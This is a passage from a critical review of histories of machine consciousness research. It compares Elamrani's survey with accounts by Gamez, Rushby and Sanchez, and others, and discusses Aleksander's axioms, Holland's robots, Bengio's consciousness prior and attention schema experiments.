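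The same people kept meeting, and by 2004 they had funding. Aleksander's slides list £500,000 from a British research council for Holland to study robot consciousness, and a European funding call for systems aware of themselves and the world. But they were still arguing about the basics. A conference in Stirling on brain-inspired systems that year scheduled a debate titled "Machine Consciousness: Does it Make Sense?"

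The Hertfordshire organisers, Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, called their field "swiftly emerging" and its latest work "next-generation", but admitted that nobody agreed on what the first generation had been. They wrote that many researchers took an "engineering" approach, in which success meant building a system that did the kinds of things for which a human needs consciousness. This let the researchers work without first settling whether such a system felt anything. At Helsinki, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008) found that many participants thought even very simple systems could have reflective consciousness if they had the right architecture. Goertzel thought reflective consciousness would take a great deal of knowledge and experience.

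### Aleksander's five axioms

Elamrani covers the early machines in a single sentence, dividing them into robots and cognitive architectures (general designs for a mind). Aleksander's work is among the architectures. He used introspection to list what being conscious seemed to involve for him, then asked what mechanism a machine would need to support each item.

| Axiom | What a person notices | What the machine needs |
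|---|---|---|
| Depiction | I seem to be in the middle of a world "out there". | States that represent things and their locations |
| Imagination | I can recall scenes and invent new ones. | A way to produce similar states without the scene |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to. | A way to select what to depict or imagine |
| Planning | I imagine what I might do. | Control over sequences of imagined states |
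| Emotion | My feelings affect my decisions, and my decisions affect my feelings. | States that evaluate plans and settle which one to follow |

For the first axiom, Aleksander proposed combining signals about what the eye sees with signals from the muscles about where the eye is pointing. A patch of red then has a place in the world and stays there when the eye moves. He cited animal studies that found that the activity of visual cells depends on the direction of gaze.

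Aleksander combined the mechanisms in what he called a kernel architecture, which has four modules. One depicts what the senses take in, and another stores experience and produces thoughts about things that aren't present. An emotion module evaluates these thoughts, and an action module carries out the best plan. In Aleksander's simulations, each artificial neuron keeps a table of input patterns and the outputs it has learned for them. It responds to a new pattern with the output for the closest match. One robot kept a picture of its surroundings from its own point of view, recalled things it wasn't attending to, and sought out a colour of interest. Aleksander judged that it met the first three axioms and half of the fourth.

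Aleksander considered his five axioms necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and said that a sufficient set might be very large and depend on who was investigating. Koch and Tononi doubt that all five are necessary. They point out that people with damage to the front of the brain can lose their emotional responses but still see and hear much as others do. They also describe an experiment in which pictures of nudes drew people's attention even though they never consciously saw them, and argue that people can be conscious of things without attending to them. If they are right, Aleksander described the consciousness of a healthy, alert adult, and a machine could be conscious without having all of its features.

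### Holland and Goodman's simulated robot

Holland and Goodman observed that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be intelligent, and reasoned that an intelligent animal probably controls its behaviour with a model that predicts what will happen next. At Banbury, in *(Autonomous robots) + (Dynamic environment) + (Intelligent control) = Consciousness?*, they proposed starting with a simple robot and making its surroundings steadily harder to cope with, while improving its ability to build models. They expected its model to eventually split into a model of the world and a model of itself, and speculated that the self-model would be conscious. Throughout, they would monitor the robot's internal processes for signs of consciousness.

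Gamez describes an early step they took with a simulated Khepera, a small research robot. The robot had rangefinders to measure the distance to nearby obstacles and a program for following walls and avoiding collisions. As it moved, a learning method developed by two other researchers regularly sampled its sensor readings together with its motor commands and grouped similar combinations into a few "concepts". One concept might be a wall close on the left while the robot drives straight ahead. Because such combinations often stay the same for a while, the robot could store a long journey compactly as a list of concepts and the number of times each was repeated.

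Holland and Goodman read the model out by taking each stored concept in turn, plotting the movement it recorded, and drawing the obstacles at the distances it recorded. This produced a map of the environment as the robot had stored it. They found that the model could control the robot accurately, handle new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions.

They didn't claim that the robot was conscious. The experiment tested whether a machine can build a useful model from its own experience and whether people can inspect that model, but it didn't reach the stage at which a separate self-model was supposed to appear. A reviewer of the 2003 collection complained on Metapsychology that the two researchers had set out a plan for a series of robots but seemed to have worked only with simulations. The reviewer also said that the idea of a robot that includes itself in its model of the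 world was not new. Minsky had written about self-models in machines in the 1960s.

Holland's later robot, CRONOS, was closer to the plan. Its body imitated human bones and muscles. A simulated copy of the robot was meant to serve as its internal model, so that it could try out movements in imagination before making them. When Gamez wrote, the team had finished the robot and the simulation but still had to set up the experiments.

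### Other early projects

Antonio Chella and Irene Macaluso's CiceRobot guided visitors around the archaeological museum in Agrigento, Sicily. It used a three-dimensional simulation to predict what its camera would see after each movement, and corrected the simulation when the prediction was wrong. Chella and Macaluso linked this comparison between predicted and actual images to real experience, a bolder claim than Holland and Goodman made for a fairly similar mechanism.

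Pentti Haikonen, a researcher at Nokia, designed a network that closely interconnects information from the senses. He held that a perception becomes conscious when the network's modules all focus on the same thing. The network was still under construction when Gamez wrote. Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley worked on theory, asking what kind of virtual machine (a machine that exists as software on a physical one) could support consciousness.

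### The two journals

Banbury speakers wrote or co-wrote five of the papers in the 2003 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that Holland edited, according to its contents page at Ingenta Connect. Machine consciousness got its own journal in 2009, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which was supposed to mark the field's arrival. Elamrani, citing an article from 2020, says that it was "recently rebranded" as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, but this leaves out the five years in which the journal did not appear. Its sixth volume came out in 2014, and the renamed journal began with volume seven in 2020.

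### Why build a conscious machine?

The records of these years largely support Elamrani's view that researchers had two motives, explaining natural consciousness and building better AI. Aleksander wanted machines, such as a robot that could explore Mars by itself, with abilities that living things have because they are conscious. He also wanted to study consciousness "with engineering clarity". Franklin hoped IDA would automate office work and lead to testable ideas about how people make decisions. But some researchers also wanted a conscious machine for its own sake. At Banbury, Holland and Goodman presented their plan as a strategy for building a conscious robot, and the Hertfordshire organisers listed creating conscious machines and modelling natural minds as separate goals.

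Elamrani hopes that artificial consciousness may eventually "unveil the mystery of phenomenal experience". Dietrich had already argued against this at Banbury, in a talk written with Valerie Hardcastle called "Can a machine be conscious? Sure, but it won't help". He starts from what he calls the Cartesian intuition, the feeling that our experiences could be exactly as they are whatever the physical world is like. For example, someone can dream of hang gliding in Tibet while asleep at home, and then wonder whether being at home is a dream too. Dietrich thinks this intuition makes every physical explanation of consciousness seem to leave something out. He also thinks that being conscious causes the intuition, so no discovery will get rid of it. Engineers who built a conscious machine and understood every part of it would still find it easy to imagine the same parts working without any experience,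 so they would have only a "thin theory".

This argument is about whether an explanation would satisfy us, but an unsatisfying theory can still be true. A thin theory that correctly identified which brain-damaged patients were conscious would be extremely useful. It would be hard to get one from a machine, though, because researchers would first have to know the machine was conscious, and Dietrich says we have no test for this yet.

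His claim about the cause of the intuition is also open to doubt. Minsky and Graziano both attribute such convictions to people's simplified models of themselves. If they are right, engineers could give a machine a similar self-model, see whether it consistently claimed to have experiences that were more than physical, and trace how it produced that claim. The machine wouldn't need to be conscious, so even Weak AC could help explain why theories of consciousness seem unsatisfying.

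## What publication counts and other reviews show about the field's periods

Elamrani opens the survey with publication counts from Google Scholar. A search for "artificial consciousness" or "machine consciousness" returned 166 results for 1950 to 2009, 343 for 2010 to 2019, and 480 for 2020 to early 2025. The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are easier to compare.

| Period | Results | Results per year |
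|---|---|---|
| 1950–2009 | 166 | about 3 |
| 2010–2019 | 343 | about 34 |
| 2020–early 2025 | 480 | about 93 |

The rate probably came much closer to doubling between the first two periods than to growing twelvefold. The twelvefold figure relies on an average over the first sixty years, and few people used either name for most of that time. If all 166 results came from 2000 to 2009, that decade would have had about 17 a year, and the 2010s would only have doubled it. The counts also can't show whether anything changed around the Banbury workshop in 2001, because that year falls within the first period, but separate counts for each year could.

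Elamrani doesn't give the search settings. She may have searched only titles, because the totals look low for a full-text search, which should also have found every paper that cites the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. If so, the search missed much of the work she describes, since none of the recent systems in her timeline has either phrase in its paper's title. It would still have counted an article arguing that machine consciousness is impossible.

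Elamrani also doesn't correct the counts for the growth of academic publishing. This matters less for the latest rise, because publishing as a whole would have had to nearly triple in about eight years to explain it. So interest has very likely grown since 2020, though the counts don't separate work on building conscious systems from writing about whether chatbots are conscious.

### The tests of the 2010s

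The 2019 review by Elamrani and Roman Yampolskiy covers tests for machine consciousness proposed over the previous decade. That decade makes up most of the period for which her later history lists no machines, so research continued during that time. They found that tests of a system's architecture could apparently address qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Tests of behaviour were more practical but relied more on people interpreting the results afterwards. The review also compared disciplines and places, and used citation measures to identify the most influential tests.

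In the survey, Elamrani recalls that the researchers' backgrounds influenced what they looked for. Engineers tended to concentrate on "self", and neuroscientists on "qualia". This makes sense, because an engineer can give a robot a model of itself but doesn't know how to give it qualia. Elamrani similarly says that AI developers have already built most of the features in the review, except qualia, to some extent.

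Tests are a narrow sample of a field's work, but the pattern suggests that nearly twenty years after the Banbury meeting, the two groups who met there were looking for rather different things. They used the same name for their field and, for a while, shared a journal, but it is less clear that they were working on the same problem.

### The dates in Elamrani's timeline

Several entries in the survey's timeline of global workspace and attention schema work had appeared earlier than the dates suggest:

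- **Attention schema theory:** the timeline has 2013, but Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, date the first proposal to 2011.
- **The consciousness prior:** the timeline has 2019, but Yoshua Bengio first posted the paper in 2017.
- **The "standard model" that joins the two theories:** the timeline has 2020, the date of the journal issue, but Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, had published it online in September 2019.
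- **The shared workspace for neural networks:** the timeline has 2022, but Brain Networks Laboratory (2021), a university group's website, quotes Bengio announcing the paper in March 2021.

A year or two makes little difference to most of these. It matters for the consciousness prior, because Bengio rewrote the paper in between.

### Two versions of the consciousness prior

In machine learning, a prior is an assumption about the world that guides what a system learns. In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) wanted networks to learn abstract concepts, and gave the example of a pile of blocks that might fall off a table. It can be easy to predict whether the pile will fall, even though predicting every pixel of the fall is hopeless. A system that has to make useful predictions from a few variables should therefore learn variables such as "will fall".

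In his design, one network summarises everything the system has observed in a large representation, *h*. A second network, *C*, picks out a few elements of it, which form the "conscious state", *c*:

*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ)

Here *t* is the current moment, so the choice depends on the current representation and the previous conscious state. The last term, *z*, is random noise, which lets the system try out different thoughts. A third network checks an earlier thought against what happened later.

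Bengio warned that if the attention mechanism were rewarded only for correct predictions, the system would attend to things that are trivially easy to predict. He suggested using the rewards the system gets for its actual task, but left the question open. He recommended starting with toy experiments but did not report any.

For the idea of consciousness, the 2017 version relies on John Locke, a Wikipedia definition and a philosophical encyclopedia. It doesn't mention global workspace theory. In the revision of December 2019, Bengio described the paper as "anchored" on that theory, and connected conscious processing with the slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He also stated the assumption mathematically:

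*P*(*S*) = (1/*Z*) ∏ *f*ⱼ(*S*ⱼ)

This gives the probability of a whole set of high-level variables, *S*, as a product of factors, with *Z* making the probabilities add up to one. Each factor *f*ⱼ involves only a small group of variables, *S*ⱼ. Bengio compared this to sentences, which convey information with just a few concepts. For instance, "knife" and "fork" often appear together in statements about someone eating.

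Elamrani names Kahneman's work and global workspace theory as the two sources of inspiration for Bengio's consciousness prior. That fits the 2019 version, but the 2017 version already had the selection mechanism without either of them. Bengio may well have known global workspace theory by then, since the mechanism closely resembles it. Still, judging from the two versions, it seems more likely that he, as a machine-learning researcher, found a theory of consciousness that suited his mechanism than that he built the mechanism from the theory. The convergence of AI and consciousness science that Elamrani describes did happen here, but partly through reinterpreting an existing mechanism.

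### An experiment with an attention schema

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, proposed that a brain controls its attention better when it has a simplified model of that attention. Wilterson and Graziano tested this by training a small neural network to play catch. A ball falls through a ten-by-ten-pixel grid in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the network must move a paddle under it. Random noise covers the grid above the paddle's row, except in a three-by-three-pixel "spotlight" that the network can move. The attention schema is a second grid that shows where the spotlight is but has no information about the ball.

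At each step, the network gained half a point if the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. It also gained two points for a catch and lost two for a miss. Wilterson and Graziano trained five copies, with different random starting weights, on 150,000 games each.

With the schema, the networks averaged about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking, keeping the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the ten steps. They scored about 0.8 out of 2 for catching, or roughly seven catches in ten games. Networks trained without the schema scored only about 0.4 for tracking, or 5.4 steps. Turning the schema off in networks that had learned to use it also made them perform much worse.

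Wilterson and Graziano argue that the networks without a schema had the information they needed, because the clear patch in the noisy grid already shows where the spotlight is. But the network has to find nine clean pixels among a hundred, so it isn't very surprising that a separate map helps. They also supplied the map themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would develop one on its own. They admit that a larger network, or much more training, might have made the map unnecessary.

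Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their agent is conscious. The agent has a simple version of the information that, according to their attention schema theory, makes people believe they have subjective experience, so the "yes" depends on the theory being correct. Elamrani calls the agent the first computational implementation of the theory, but Wilterson and Graziano cite at least one earlier study in which an attention schema seemed to help an artificial agent.

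The timeline ends with *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, a 2023 workshop paper about several agents working together. It starts from the prediction that an agent can use its own attention schema to infer what other agents are attending to. The prediction goes back to an early version of attention schema theory. According to the scoping review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano and Kastner proposed that the brain works out its own awareness with the same machinery it uses to work out other people's.

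*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) came out four months before the survey and gives this idea more support. Agents with a schema were better at categorising other agents' attention, and their own attention was easier for others to categorise. Pairs of agents with a schema were also better at painting a scene together, which required them to predict each other. The improvement was specific to tasks of this kind, and a general increase in network complexity didn't explain it. This is better evidence for the social part of the theory than the game of catch, which involved only one agent.

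### What a timeline of two theories leaves out

The Memphis group designed IDA, its Navy job-placement agent, around a global workspace in the late 1990s. A reader of the timeline could easily think that engineers took thirty years to try global workspace theory, because it places the theory in 1988 and its use in deep learning from 2021, with mostly theoretical work in between.

Choosing different theories would also change the field's timeline. In *Technology and Consciousness*, Rushby and Sanchez (2018) report that the robots of Owen Holland, Antonio Chella and others relied on "reflection", meaning a system's model of its own operation, or on higher-order thought, meaning thoughts about thoughts. A timeline of self-models could start with Minsky in the 1960s and would have many entries in the 2000s, when Elamrani's has no machines. Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant that had to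 communicate its needs to a human operator to survive, would appear on neither timeline, because Cotterill based it on his own theory.

Elamrani presents her timeline as a history of the "synergy" between two theories. She describes other work separately, including the Conscious Turing Machine, which defines consciousness in terms of theoretical computer science, and the Projective Consciousness Model, which uses geometry. The problem is therefore one of emphasis. The survey's only timeline suggests a steady movement towards a single model, but the rest of the field doesn't show this movement.

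### Other histories of the field

Several reviewers have covered the same research with different starting points.

Gamez sorts the work by what researchers were trying to reproduce. He begins by describing a revival of interest in human consciousness over the previous ten years, or since about 1997. He doesn't name a turning point, and he lists the meetings from 2001 onwards only in a footnote. He features Aleksander and gives a lot of space to Holland's robot CRONOS, a project he worked on himself.

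Gamez also used a different rule from Elamrani's to decide which work to include. He left out robots by Krichmar and Edelman that modelled a brain architecture associated with consciousness, because the two researchers hadn't explicitly linked this work to consciousness. Elamrani's definition would include them. Gamez wasn't entirely consistent, since he included the robot Cog because of Dennett's argument about it.

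The title of Reggia's 2013 article, *The rise of machine consciousness*, suggests growth in the years for which Elamrani lists no machines. The article covers the use of computational models to study consciousness, and Rushby and Sanchez refer readers to it for systems based on global workspace theory or integrated information theory. Elamrani's survey cites neither Gamez nor Reggia, which may help explain the gap in the middle of its list of machines.

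Rushby and Sanchez wrote their account after eight workshops on technology and consciousness in 2017. They begin with experiments by Tihamér Nemes in the 1960s, when, they say, people didn't sharply distinguish intelligence from consciousness, or cybernetics from what became AI. They trace the modern view of robot consciousness to Aleksander in 1992 and call CRONOS the first large project. They cite the Banbury workshop only later, to support the claim that no known law rules out conscious machines.

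Rushby and Sanchez also think the field lost momentum. Its journal stopped publishing in 2014, and they suggest that this may be why recent work was going over old ground. Their example is a 2017 paper in which Dehaene, Lau and Kouider argued that a machine with a global workspace and self-monitoring would behave as though it were conscious. Critics replied that the paper should have addressed whether such a machine would experience anything. Rushby and Sanchez were disappointed that people were still having this argument. One example doesn't establish a decline, but it is some evidence against Elamrani's description of the same years as a convergence.

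Yamada, Baladram and Lin (2022), in *Progress in Research on Implementing Machine Consciousness*, begin with three booms in AI, the third of which produced systems that surpassed people in some ways. They cover only attempts to implement consciousness on devices, so they discuss systems more than theorists. Like Elamrani, they distinguish research that aims to explain human consciousness from research that aims to improve AI. They found no breakthrough likely to produce machine consciousness soon, and no method for telling whether a system had it. Elamrani could still be right to call the consciousness prior an important step, because an idea can improve AI without bringing a conscious machine closer.

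| Account | Starting point | Turning point | Main figures or systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elamrani | Early computing and neural networks | The 2001 workshop, then the consciousness prior | Baars, Dehaene, Graziano, Bengio |
| Gamez | Revived interest in consciousness, late 1990s | None named | Aleksander, Holland |
| Rushby and Sanchez | Nemes in the 1960s | Aleksander's proposal of 1992 | Aleksander, Holland, Chella |
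| Yamada and colleagues | Three AI booms | The third boom, but no breakthrough in consciousness | Systems built on devices |

Only Elamrani makes the 2001 workshop the central event. The other accounts don't contradict her, because a first major meeting and a first modern proposal are different kinds of beginning. But Aleksander is more prominent in two of them than in her survey, which mentions him once, in a list of citations.

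### The choice of name

Gamez expected "machine consciousness" to become the standard name because organisers were using it for their meetings. Reggia also used it, as did Rushby and Sanchez, and Yamada and colleagues. Elamrani prefers "artificial consciousness" for its connection with AI. She suggests keeping "machine consciousness" for cases where the hardware or physical mechanism matters, though she accepts that people generally use the two terms interchangeably.

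Elamrani's distinction doesn't match past usage very well. Gamez's "machine consciousness" included software such as IDA, which had no body. The name she prefers also makes the field look like a natural branch of AI, while the older name leaves more room for robotics and cybernetics. Her publication counts can't show which name has become more common, because she searched for both together. The journal that returned in 2020 uses neither name in its title, which lists "artificial intelligence" and "consciousness" side by side.

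### From building to assessing

The field has moved on since the last entry in Elamrani's timeline. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues drew up indicators of consciousness from leading theories and applied them to existing systems, including language models. Elamrani lists this work under implementations of artificial consciousness, but Butlin and colleagues were assessing systems that other people had built, mostly for other purposes. A history written now could reasonably treat such assessments as a separate period.

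*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) belongs to it. The model starts with a probability that a system is conscious, one in six in the standard version, and updates it using evidence from indicators. Its makers don't claim that one in six is correct, and the starting probability affects the result. When they started at one half, the evidence counted in favour of consciousness in language models if they held that figure loosely, but against it if they held the figure more firmly. The model ranks systems in the same order whatever the starting probability, so its comparisons between systems are more dependable than the probability it gives for any one of them.
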